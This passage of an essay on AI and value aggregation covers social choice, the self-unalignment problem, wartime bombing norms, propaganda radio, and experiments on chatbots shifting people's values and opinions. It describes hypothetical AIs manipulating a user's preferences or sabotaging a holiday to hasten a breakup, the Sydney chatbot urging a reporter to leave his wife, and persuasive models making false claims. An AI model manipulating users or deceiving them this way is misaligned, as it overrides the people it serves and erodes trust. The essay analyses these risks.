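Whatever the AI picks, most voters would prefer something else. If it kept switching to the option a majority preferred, it would cycle endlessly from police to tax cut to park and back to police. If each switch wasted 10 percent of the remaining money, less than half would be left after seven switches.

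The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Each voter's preferences here are consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the AI combines them.

The AI could use a different rule, but then the winner would depend on which rule it used. If it counts only first choices, the police win. If it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the park wins with 110 points, against 105 for the police and 85 for the tax cut. If it holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the option that enters last always wins. An AI that chose the order could therefore choose the outcome, and could truthfully tell everyone that each vote was fair.

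How often cycles occur depends on what people disagree about. With three voters and three options there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If all combinations were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 6 percent of the time, or about 9 percent with a very large number of voters. With an odd number of voters, cycles can't occur if the options lie along a single line, such as from low to high taxes, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In that case the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The town has a cycle because its voters care about safety, greenery and money at once.

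A better voting rule won't fully solve the problem. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and doesn't make one person a dictator. The AI could instead ask people how strongly they feel, but they would have a reason to exaggerate.

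One person's preferences can also form a cycle. If Anna compares three jobs on pay, interest and length of commute, and always prefers the job that is better on two of the three, she can end up preferring the first job to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In practice she would probably decide that one criterion matters most, or get tired of comparing and choose for another reason, such as a nicer office.

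### The self-unalignment problem

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that plans for aligning AI usually ignore this kind of conflict. In their simple model, a person or a group has three elements:

- Parts that want different things. In a country these could be citizens, and in Anna they could be her ambition and her love of her friends.
- A shared picture of the world.
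- A process that combines what the parts want into actions, such as an election or Anna making up her mind.

"What Anna wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether Anna would count as aligned with herself by the standards an AI has to meet. By most of them, either she would not or the answer is unclear.

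They find a fault in each of the main ways an AI could respond. One is to act on what the process produces, which usually means following instructions. The AI would then neglect whatever the process neglects, as elections neglect some voters. A clever AI might also learn how the process works and tamper with it. For example, if Anna asks for help being more productive at work, it could make her stop caring about her friends, and she would then approve of the result.

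The AI could instead serve the parts directly and combine them better than Anna does. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a man who asks an AI to help him choose a nice place for a holiday with his partner. After simulating years of his inner dialogue, the AI concludes that he really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to hasten the breakup.

A third response is to have the AI learn everything about the person, including the parts and the process, and then give all of it more thinking power. They think large language models do something like this by default. But some parts may be easier to learn or enlarge than others, so the outcome could depend more on the technology than on the person.

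They also go through more specific ideas.

| Idea | Fault |
|---|---|
| Use people's preferences about their own preferences | The conflict moves up a level, where it can again settle in several different ways |
| Let people deliberate for thousands of years | The AI that arranges this would already have to be well aligned |
| Give each part more thinking power and let the parts bargain | Some parts may gain more than others, and nobody knows whether the old balance should survive |
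| Use social choice theory, the study of rules for combining preferences | It usually assumes that everyone sees the world the same way, and it neglects limited reasoning and changing preferences |
| Use markets | Values that take little computing to work out may get a larger share, and traders can collude |
| Do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, a proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition | It aims at the right problem but is too vague to train a system on |

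The researcher Andrew Critch proved a theorem about people who share a machine but have different beliefs. If the machine's plan is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, it must over time favour whoever predicts best. Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal influence. Each morning she thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain, and he thinks 40 percent. Every rainy day doubles her influence relative to his, because 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, and after five rainy days in a row she has 32 times as much. Both would have agreed to this at the start, since each expected to be right. Kulveit and Hadshar call it "somewhat cruel", and it is hard to see why being bad at forecasting rain should reduce Ben's say in unrelated decisions, such as where they have lunch.

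The commenter Charlie Steiner isn't troubled that preferences about preferences could settle in several ways, because many of the results would be good. Kulveit replies that he worries more about people setting up a process they don't understand than about the number of possible results. Another commenter proposes giving up on values and telling the AI to follow instructions without doing damage. But people also disagree about what counts as damage, as when some consider gender-transition surgery a harm and others a benefit. A strict ban on risking damage would also rule out nearly everything.

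Kulveit and Hadshar are right that somebody has to choose how an AI handles people's inner conflicts, or the choice will be made by accident. Their example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter in 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a great story, which he got. Microsoft wanted the chatbot to be both engaging and inoffensive. If people can decide afterwards which of these wants the chatbot should have satisfied, they can describe almost any behaviour as aligned.

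Their objections are less worrying for an ordinary assistant, because many of them concern an AI vastly more capable than the person it serves. An assistant booking a holiday can ask whether the couple want to go together, and then book somewhere pleasant. Nora Ammann's standard, that an AI shouldn't change people's values by illegitimate means, would also rule out turning Anna against her friends. A sensible rule for now is to follow people's own decisions and not try to shift the balance between the competing parts of them, although that still neglects the parts that usually lose.

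### Cooperating without agreeing

Most of the ideas Kulveit and Hadshar discuss are ways to combine everyone's wants into a single answer. Often no single answer is needed, because people with different values can live by them side by side, an arrangement called pluralism. Australians and Pakistanis can trade with each other even though their countries have different divorce laws. Catholics and Protestants in Europe fought for generations over which faith the state should impose, and eventually found it easier to let both worship.

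When people do have to decide together, they can bargain. The town could divide its money between police, a park and a tax cut. But bargaining under majority rule can go in circles too. Suppose the town has $90,000 and each group gets $30,000. The retired people and the shopkeepers could vote to take $45,000 each and leave the families with nothing. The families could then offer the shopkeepers $55,000 and keep $35,000, and the retired people could in turn offer to split all the money evenly with the families.

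Real towns mostly don't do this, because they have rules that stop it. For example, a council votes once and the budget stands for a year, or a constitution protects some things from the majority altogether. These rules produce a decision that people can accept and later change, which is usually good enough even though the rules don't find the option everyone prefers.

A harder problem with bargaining is that the result depends on what people can do without each other. The mathematician John Nash argued in 1950 that a reasonable bargain maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. Suppose Anna and Ben are planning a holiday, and both value staying at home at 0.

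| Holiday | Worth to Anna | Worth to Ben | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Lake | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Beach | 1 | 8 | 8 |

They go to the lake. But if Ben's cousin offers him a trip worth 6 to him, he won't accept the lake any more, and Anna can only travel with him if they go to the beach. Neither of them has changed their values, but Ben needs Anna less because he has another offer.

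Bargaining over values works badly for those with nothing to offer or threaten, including children, animals and people not yet born. Pluralism can also fail people within each group. An agreement that every country may keep its own laws does little for a Pakistani woman who wants a divorce. Pluralism also won't satisfy people who think the other side is harming someone. An opponent of abortion who believes it kills a child won't accept that others may have abortions as long as nobody forces her to have one.

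Pluralism also depends on people remaining different, which they might not if they all took advice from the same few AI systems. AI could make bargaining easier, for instance by finding deals, like the lake, that two stubborn people would miss. But it could also reduce some people's need to compromise, as the cousin did for Ben. A government or company that can use AI to do its work depends less on the people who used to do it, and so has less reason to compromise with them.

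## What new weapons and radio did to existing values

People with conflicting values can often live side by side while none of them can do the others much harm. New technology can change that. People may abandon a restraint once technology makes breaking it useful, as happened with the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Hostility that people already feel may also start to do more damage, as it did with radio in Germany and Rwanda.

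### From condemnation to the Tokyo raid

In 1937, Japanese aircraft bombed Chinese cities. The League of Nations condemned the attacks, and the United States said that general bombing of an area full of peaceful people was contrary to "principles of law and of humanity". The Japanese Ministry for Foreign Affairs replied that Nanking, the Chinese capital, was the "pivotal base" for Chinese military operations. Japan was defending the bombing as an attack on a military target, without claiming a right to kill civilians.

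A year later the League's Assembly, with 49 states represented, adopted three principles: intentional bombing of civilians is illegal, airmen must aim at military targets they can identify, and they must not hit nearby civilians through negligence. A British minister recited these principles to Parliament (Hansard, 1939). Asked when the resolution would take effect, the minister said this was under consideration.

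On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments that might fight to promise never to bomb civilians or unfortified cities (Roosevelt, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, 1939). He called such bombing "inhuman barbarism", but the promise would bind each country only if its opponents kept to the same rules. The British government (1939) and the French government welcomed the appeal. Hitler said he had told his air force to attack only military objectives, and threatened a terrible answer if the enemy did otherwise. Within two weeks his headquarters announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland (The Spectator, *News of the Week*, 1939).

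Five and a half years after Roosevelt's appeal, American bombers burned down nearly sixteen square miles of Tokyo in one night. Britain and the United States had adopted this kind of bombing separately, each through a series of smaller steps.

Britain's Royal Air Force at first lost as many as half the aircraft it sent on some daylight raids, according to War on the Rocks' *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn*, so it switched to flying at night. Crews couldn't find their targets in the dark. In August 1941 a civil servant named David Butt compared the crews' claims with photographs. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it, and over the industrial Ruhr only one in ten.

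A circle with a radius of five miles covers about 79 square miles. If bombs fell evenly across it, a factory covering a tenth of a square mile would receive about one bomb in 800, and two thirds of the attacking aircraft didn't even get within five miles of the target. Given Butt's figures, Britain could either bomb targets much bigger than a factory or bomb Germany very little.

Retaliation had already pushed Britain towards bombing whole cities. After German bombs fell on London in August 1940, Churchill ordered an attack on Berlin. After the raid on Coventry that November, the British public demanded that a German city be bombed in return. According to an article published by the Royal Air Force, within 24 hours Bomber Command had orders to aim at the centre of any town it attacked.

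Then, in February 1942, a British government directive made the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular, a target. The next month Churchill's scientific adviser proposed destroying workers' homes, a policy that officials called "dehousing". War on the Rocks points out that nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant or how it would win the war, and German bombing seemed to have raised morale in Britain.

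The Americans entered the war with a doctrine of precision bombing, which meant flying by day and hitting factories, railways and power stations. They kept to it in Europe despite heavy losses. In one attack on Schweinfurt, German defences shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers, and in April 1944 the Americans lost 422 heavy bombers. But bombing called "precise" could still be very inaccurate. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *The most humane of all weapons*, cite an air commander who calculated that hitting a canal lock nine times would take more than 120 bombers and more than 1,000 bombs, which meant more than 99 percent of the bombs would miss. Crews also began using radar to aim through cloud. Radar showed large objects best, such as railway yards, which often had houses next to them.

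Even this much precision failed over Japan. The B-29, a new long-range bomber, began raiding Tokyo in earnest in November 1944, and bombs often fell miles from their targets because of cloud and the jet stream, according to American Heritage. The Americans attacked the Nakajima aircraft factory repeatedly without destroying it. Losses rose in January 1945, though *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, says they weren't prohibitive. By then the air force had an alternative, which was to burn Japan's cities. Planners had begun studying targets in Japan in March 1943, and many of them believed that its cities would burn easily. The air force had also tested incendiary bombs on model Japanese houses.

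Curtis LeMay took command of the B-29s on 20 January 1945. On the night of 9 to 10 March he sent 334 of them over Tokyo at an average height of 7,000 feet, stripped of their guns to carry more incendiaries. Selden's *A Forgotten Holocaust* (2007) reports that the American government's own bombing survey estimated the target area to be 84.7 percent residential. The fires killed at least 83,793 people, according to Searle's *The Firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945*, and left more than a million homeless. Selden thinks even the usual estimate of 100,000 dead is too low.

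Searle calls the raid a turning point. Most earlier American raids on Japan were precision attacks that killed few civilians. Afterward, the air force put most of its effort into burning cities. In April, 327 B-29s burned another 11.4 square miles of Tokyo and killed 2,459 people. *Perdition*, an article about that April raid, calls it forgotten.

Retaliation mattered less in official American reasoning than it had in Britain, although Goddard and Larkin say that racism and a wish for revenge made Japanese suffering easier for Americans to accept. LeMay said he wanted to "shorten the war". Japan could no longer hit back, so the condition in Roosevelt's appeal gave it no protection.

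### Was there a restraint to lose?

The historian Sahr Conway-Lanz (2014), in *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II*, found that American leaders never said between 1937 and 1945 that the country had stopped valuing civilian lives. After the burning of Dresden in February 1945, the Secretary of War said that American policy had not changed and that the targets were military. After Tokyo, an air force spokesman denied any change in the policy of "pin-point" bombing. President Truman at first described Hiroshima as "a Japanese Army base". According to Conway-Lanz, the meaning of "military target" changed instead, expanding to include transport networks, arms factories and the people who worked in them.

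Goddard and Larkin question how old the restraint was. They analysed 79 articles from the *New York Times* and law journals between 1922 and 1935, and found the moral arguments about bombing almost evenly split. One camp said that airmen must spare civilians. The other was led by the American air commander Billy Mitchell and was not a fringe group after the trench warfare of the First World War. It said that terrifying civilians was the humane choice, because it would end a war quickly or deter it altogether.

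Most scholars think the American air force accepted the norm against bombing civilians only in the decades after 1945, and that precise weapons then made it easier to obey. Goddard and Larkin argue that the change came in the mid-1930s and that the weapons came first. Air officers wanted independence from the army and navy, whose spokesmen attacked them for planning to kill civilians. Then the B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight, which the navy had sponsored for hitting ships, made precision bombing look possible, and the airmen adopted their critics' moral argument. Some were sincere. Others were more like Major Harold George, who testified in 1934 that military targets were better because bombing them was effective, not because it was humane.

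The norm also changed when the air force adopted it. Bombing "discriminately" came to mean following a precise procedure, whether or not civilians survived. An officer who sent 120 bombers to hit one canal lock could feel that he was obeying the norm.

The two accounts fit together fairly well, since both describe a norm that outlasted the burning of cities because its meaning had loosened. But if Goddard and Larkin are right about the dates, Roosevelt was appealing to a rule about aircraft that his air force had accepted only a few years earlier and that British officers were still disputing. We can't learn much from that rule's fate about how an old and settled restraint would hold up. Sparing civilians in ground warfare is a much older idea, and with the arrival of the bomber, what it required was again in question.

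Some evidence suggests the restraint was more than talk. In private letters, where they had less reason to pose, American commanders objected to British area bombing. One called a British plan for Berlin one of the "baby killing schemes". But two senior generals, Carl Spaatz and Ira Eaker, seem to have worried at least as much about their service's reputation as about Germans. The public denials are also some evidence, since leaders don't usually lie about something unless they expect somebody to mind. Conway-Lanz concedes that few Americans protested and that nobody has properly measured what the public thought.

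Moral arguments also tended to appear when budgets were at stake. American admirals told Congress in 1949 that strategic bombing was "morally wrong", when the navy was competing with the air force for money, as it had in the 1920s.

### The same aircraft in Korea

The Korean War comes close to a test of whether the ability to burn cities is enough to end restraint, because the United States had the bombers, the incendiaries and the experience of using them from the first day. In July 1950 General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the B-29s, proposed burning five North Korean industrial cities. General Douglas MacArthur answered that he was "not prepared to go that far yet", and his headquarters limited the bombers to specific military targets.

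The restraint lasted about four months. In early November, when Chinese soldiers entered the war, MacArthur's command began deliberately destroying cities in enemy hands. One of the first it chose was Sinuiju, a provincial capital with more than 60,000 people. A general had asked to burn it because of heavy anti-aircraft fire from the city and from across the Chinese border. Twelve years earlier, a telegram signed by the American ambassador Grew had given the British view that most crews could not even identify a target as small as an anti-aircraft gun.

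American aircraft could already do in July everything they could do in November, but by November the war was going badly. So it seems that new weapons made it possible to burn cities, and commanders became willing to do it because they feared losing. The early restraint also had mixed motives. Conway-Lanz thinks Washington mainly wanted to avoid provoking the Soviet Union, and expected that bombing civilians, among other things, would provoke it.

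This suggests that restraint lasts longer when others can punish a country for abandoning it. *To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker, 2023), a student thesis covering the twentieth century and after, similarly concludes that the norm was strongest when others enforced it and that the most powerful state often weakened it. Baker measures the norm's strength by treaties and public criticism, though, so the thesis is better evidence of what governments said than of whom they bombed.

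### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. They are far more destructive than incendiaries, and nine countries have them, but no country has used one in war since August 1945. The United States didn't use them in Korea when it was retreating, or in Vietnam, where it lost to an enemy that had none.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the long record of non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo, a norm that makes using them almost unthinkable. Others credit deterrence, since an attack on a Soviet ally might have started a nuclear war, or point to doubts that many targets were worth a nuclear strike. All three probably played a part. We can't tell from this record how much restraint would remain if a leader could use the weapons safely and to real advantage.

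In the survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in a remote laboratory. About one in five respondents preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely as a conventional strike to destroy the target, and about half did when it was twice as likely. Most people apparently disliked nuclear weapons somewhat but would use them if the alternative was likely to fail. British and American commanders came to bomb cities in roughly the same way.

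In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave respondents a scenario in which Iran sinks an American ship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. Respondents could continue the ground war, in which 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

| Proposed attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to continuing the ground war |
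|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | About 67% |
| Nuclear bomb | 100,000 | About 56% |
| Nuclear bomb | 2 million | About 48% |

Support for the attack fell by about 11 points when it used nuclear instead of conventional weapons, and by about another 8 when it killed twenty times as many people. So the specific aversion to nuclear weapons was modest, and the number of foreigners killed affected support surprisingly little.

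These results come from a questionnaire about an imaginary war. Respondents had only two options, saw no Iranian casualties, and would not have had to give the order themselves. A president would also have to consider allies, other nuclear powers and the effect on future conflicts. Still, the results are worrying for anyone who hopes the public would stop a leader from using nuclear weapons. Restraint probably depends more on governments and fear of the consequences than on what ordinary citizens value.

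The norm could also loosen as the norm on bombing did. Governments have mostly defended nuclear weapons by arguing that the threat to destroy cities prevents wars, which is close to Billy Mitchell's argument. Some American writers now argue that small, accurate nuclear weapons could spare civilians and so be ethical to use. Goddard and Larkin note the resemblance to the 1930s. A government that accepted this newer argument could use a nuclear weapon and say, perhaps sincerely, that it had kept the rule against targeting civilians.

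### German radio under two governments

Radio spread through Germany in the 1920s, and within a few years it served two governments with opposite aims. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used this to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of whoever controlled it. The paper compared places with strong and weak radio signals.

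From 1929 Germany's democratic government broadcast political news favourable to itself. Support for the Nazis grew across the country, but more slowly where people could listen to the radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations switched to Nazi propaganda. Five weeks later, in the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete, access to radio helped the Nazis, although the transmitters and most of the listeners were the same.

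That shift is hard to explain by radio itself, or by a lasting difference between towns with good and bad reception. If towns with good reception had simply been more liberal, they should have stayed more liberal in March. They could have responded differently to Hitler's appointment, but the change of broadcaster is the more natural explanation.

Once in power, the Nazis broadcast antisemitic propaganda to everyone by radio. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and other antisemitic acts in places with a history of antisemitism, but reduced them in places with little such history. They measured that history partly by whether a place's people had attacked Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. The propaganda seems to have put off people who weren't already inclined to believe it.

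The same broadcasts made hostile places worse and tolerant places slightly better, which is amplification in a strict sense. An average can hide this pattern. Suppose denunciations are equally common in two towns until a broadcast raises them by 20 percent in one and lowers them by 20 percent in the other. The average effect is zero, and a researcher might report that propaganda doesn't work. Experiments on social media feeds could miss such an effect if researchers report only the average.

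Whether a town attacked its Jews in 1349 is an indirect measure of what its people valued in 1935. Towns that did may have differed from others in wealth, trade or religion, and any of these could have affected how people responded to the radio. The evidence that the radio's effect varied by place is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depended on people's existing values.

### Rwandan radio and its critics

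In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority began killing the Tutsi minority. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people. A popular radio station called RTLM had been broadcasting hatred of Tutsi since the previous year and now urged its listeners to join the killing. Many accounts treat its broadcasts as a main cause of the genocide.

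David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much difference radio made to participation in the Rwandan genocide. Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so two villages that are equally far from a transmitter and alike in most other ways may differ in reception because one sits behind a ridge. Yanagizawa-Drott used the position of the two transmitters and the shape of the land to calculate which villages could receive the station, then compared how many people in each village later faced prosecution for taking part in the genocide.

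More people took part where the signal reached. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 percent of the total, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages close to those with reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Militias that had heard the broadcasts could recruit men from neighboring villages who had not.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued against the popular view in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). RTLM didn't reach the whole country, and only about three in ten households owned a radio. The broadcasts also correspond poorly with when and where the killing started. The convicted perpetrators Straus interviewed mostly described being recruited face to face by neighbours, local officials or armed groups. Straus concludes that radio wasn't a primary cause and mattered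 only in combination with the violence already under way.

Perpetrators aren't reliable witnesses to their own motives, but few of them blamed the radio even though it would have been a convenient excuse, which supports Straus's argument. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate also has weaknesses. It uses prosecutions, which may not match who actually killed, and measures where people could have listened, not whether they did. Because it compares villages with each other, it also can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, such as encouragement to the leaders who organised the killing.

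The two are more compatible than they seem. If the station accounts for 10 percent of participation, it drew in a very large number of people, but about nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without it, which is roughly what Straus says.

Radio later served the opposite purpose in Rwanda. For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had groups of Rwandans listen for a year to a soap opera about reconciliation, while other groups listened to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought was normal and acceptable, including intermarriage, and it changed some of their behaviour, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. So it changed norms more than values, and behaviour followed the norms. RTLM may have worked similarly, by convincing people that their neighbours expected them to join in, though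 no experiment tested this.

### What carries over to AI

Bombers and radio transmitters have no goals, so these cases are relevant to human-directed AI but provide no evidence about how a standalone AI would behave. We also can't use them to estimate how often a new capability overwhelms people's restraint. Historians study Tokyo and Rwanda because they were catastrophes, and few books are written about cases where hateful people had access to a technology and it made no difference.

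The German case does show that a technology's benefits can depend on who controls it, and that control can change quickly. Radio was helping German democracy slightly until the government changed. An AI system that gives balanced answers today could give different ones after an update, a change of owner or a government order, without its users buying anything or changing their habits. Evidence that a system is harmless under its present owners is therefore only weak evidence that it would be harmless under the next ones.

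The history of bombing suggests that people can follow a rule about procedure without serving its purpose. A company or an army might promise that a person will approve every important decision its AI makes. If the system produces a thousand decisions a day, the person may approve each one in a few seconds, and everyone involved can still say they kept the promise. A rule about outcomes, such as a limit on how many people may die, is harder to satisfy this way, although people under pressure can redefine outcomes too.

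AI might make restraint easier by making force more accurate. The attacks on Japanese cities followed partly from the failure to hit factories, and better aim would have removed one reason for them. But accurate weapons have also made armies more willing to bomb inside cities. Goddard and Larkin quote an American officer on the battle for Mosul in Iraq, where fighters moved from building to building and precision strikes followed them, wrecking each building in turn.

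AI differs most from radio in how the message reaches people. Nazi radio sent the same speeches to every town, and in the less antisemitic towns they seem to have backfired. An AI system talks to people one at a time and can adjust what it says to each. A propagandist could use it to leave out whatever would repel a tolerant listener and start with something milder. How well this works depends on how much conversations with AI change people's minds, which we can learn from experiments but not from history.

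## What conversations with AI do to people's values

Suppose Anna's brother wants to take a better-paid job abroad although their mother is ill, and Anna talks it over with a chatbot. The conversation could change her in at least four ways:

- Opinion: she now thinks the government should pay people who care for sick relatives.
- Moral verdict: she now thinks it would be less wrong for her brother to go.
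- Ranking of values: she now puts achievement higher, compared with looking after family, and would do so in other decisions too.
- Lasting change: a year later she still ranks her values that way and acts on it.

Her opinion and her verdict could both change while her values stay the same, for example if the chatbot tells her that a live-in nurse costs less than she thought. Most experiments measure opinions, a few measure moral verdicts, and very few measure how people rank their values.

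### A chatbot that recommends nothing

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's priorities without trying to. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, one after another. In one, someone could take a more senior job in another city, but their partner liked it where they were. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the last, a 23-year-old who cared for a disabled sibling and paid half the family's rent had just signed a lease two hours away.

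After each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Everyone worked through their first and last dilemmas alone. Before writing about the middle one, 150 people talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text on the same screen, in which the same three AI models restated the considerations already in the dilemma. This control group helps separate the effect of a conversation from the effect of reading something an AI wrote.

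The main outcome was a single score:

personal focus = average of 7 items on openness to change and self-enhancement − average of 10 items on conservation and self-transcendence

All four groups started slightly below zero, which means they put social concerns a little ahead of personal ones. After the conversations, the chatbot groups were above zero. Compared with the change in the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini.

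To judge whether that is a lot, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores typically differ. The standard deviation was 0.84 points before anyone used AI. The result, d, was 0.51 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.37 moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile, and 0.51 to about the 70th. In Lersch's panel studies, adults changed by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, so one short conversation moved people's answers five to seven times as far as a decade usually does.

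The effect had disappeared after the last dilemma, which took about six minutes. By then, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of the gap closed because the control group's scores had risen, and the rest because the chatbot groups' scores fell back.

The conversations probably changed which values people had in mind but left the values they hold mostly unchanged. More deliberate efforts to influence values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise on caring about others that still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

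Nearly all the change was in self-enhancement, meaning power and achievement, and participants didn't report caring much less about others. It's unclear why all three chatbots moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that AI systems reflect the individualism of rich Western countries, but didn't test this. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent thinking.

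People's advice picked up words and ideas from their own chatbot, but it didn't become more alike across the group. One difference remained at the last questionnaire. People who had used a chatbot varied less in how strongly they preferred some values to others, though they were no closer to agreeing on which values came first. Nobody predicted this, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

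### Why liking the chatbot didn't matter

Participants also rated their chatbot on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, these ratings explained 7.5 percent of the differences in how far people moved. Seven sets of random numbers would explain nearly 5 percent in a group of 150, so the ratings barely predicted how far someone moved.

One reason is that people who gave a high rating on one measure usually gave high ratings on the others, so the seven measures amounted to little more than a single measure of general approval. The score for any one person's movement was also rough, because it compared answers to two different sets of 19 items.

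Another likely reason is that the ratings measured the wrong thing. If Anna spends ten minutes discussing salaries and promotions, she will probably have achievement in mind afterwards, whether or not she liked the chatbot. A company would learn very little about this kind of influence from user satisfaction surveys.

### Chatbots with a side to argue

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that did try to change people's minds. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In half the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and nudged people towards leniency if they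 had rated it above 5 and towards severity if they had rated it below 5. In the other half, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

Ratings that began above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had some ratings below 5 and came back two weeks later, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the chats about cats and dogs.

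Despite the paper's title, these are judgments about particular acts. Someone could become more forgiving of the teacher without caring any less about children. The conversations also had little lasting effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

It's also doubtful how much of the effect lasted. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway on a second rating (regression to the mean). If Anna gives the teacher an 8 partly because she is in a bad mood, she will probably give a lower number in two weeks whether or not she talks to a chatbot. Two weeks later, high ratings had indeed fallen even for the acts that people hadn't discussed.

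Teng and colleagues reply that the ratings of discussed acts moved at once, before the others did, and then held steady, which supports an immediate effect. But the gap between two sets of ratings shrinks if one holds steady while the other falls towards it, so part of the apparent persistence is probably regression. Five minutes of thinking about the teacher might also make anyone's verdict less extreme, even without a chatbot's arguments.

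AI can also influence people while they write. In an experiment published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The participants' writing leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. The assistant ran on a model far weaker than today's. Rahman and colleagues describe a later study in which most people didn't notice the influence and warnings didn't reduce it.

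### Political persuasion

The largest experiments are about political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, each instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale.

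The most effective instruction was to give lots of facts and evidence, which worked 27 percent better than just telling the model to be persuasive. Presenting a policy in terms of the listener's moral values worked worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. So the models seem to have changed opinions mainly by changing what people believed about the world, rather than by changing their values.

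The beliefs people formed weren't always true, though. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching helped the debaters a little, but they matched the AI only when the researchers also limited it to messages of human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

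AI can also change what people do. In the same series of experiments, a conversation with an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on whether people sign petitions. But a donation doesn't prove that someone's values changed, either. When participants in the fundraising experiment had another chance to give about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect.

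Changes in opinion fade more slowly than the shift in value rankings did. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

### When influence improves judgment

Influence isn't always bad for the person influenced. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people about a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 discuss it with them. Their belief weakened and was still weaker two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large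 language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to theories about events that were still developing.

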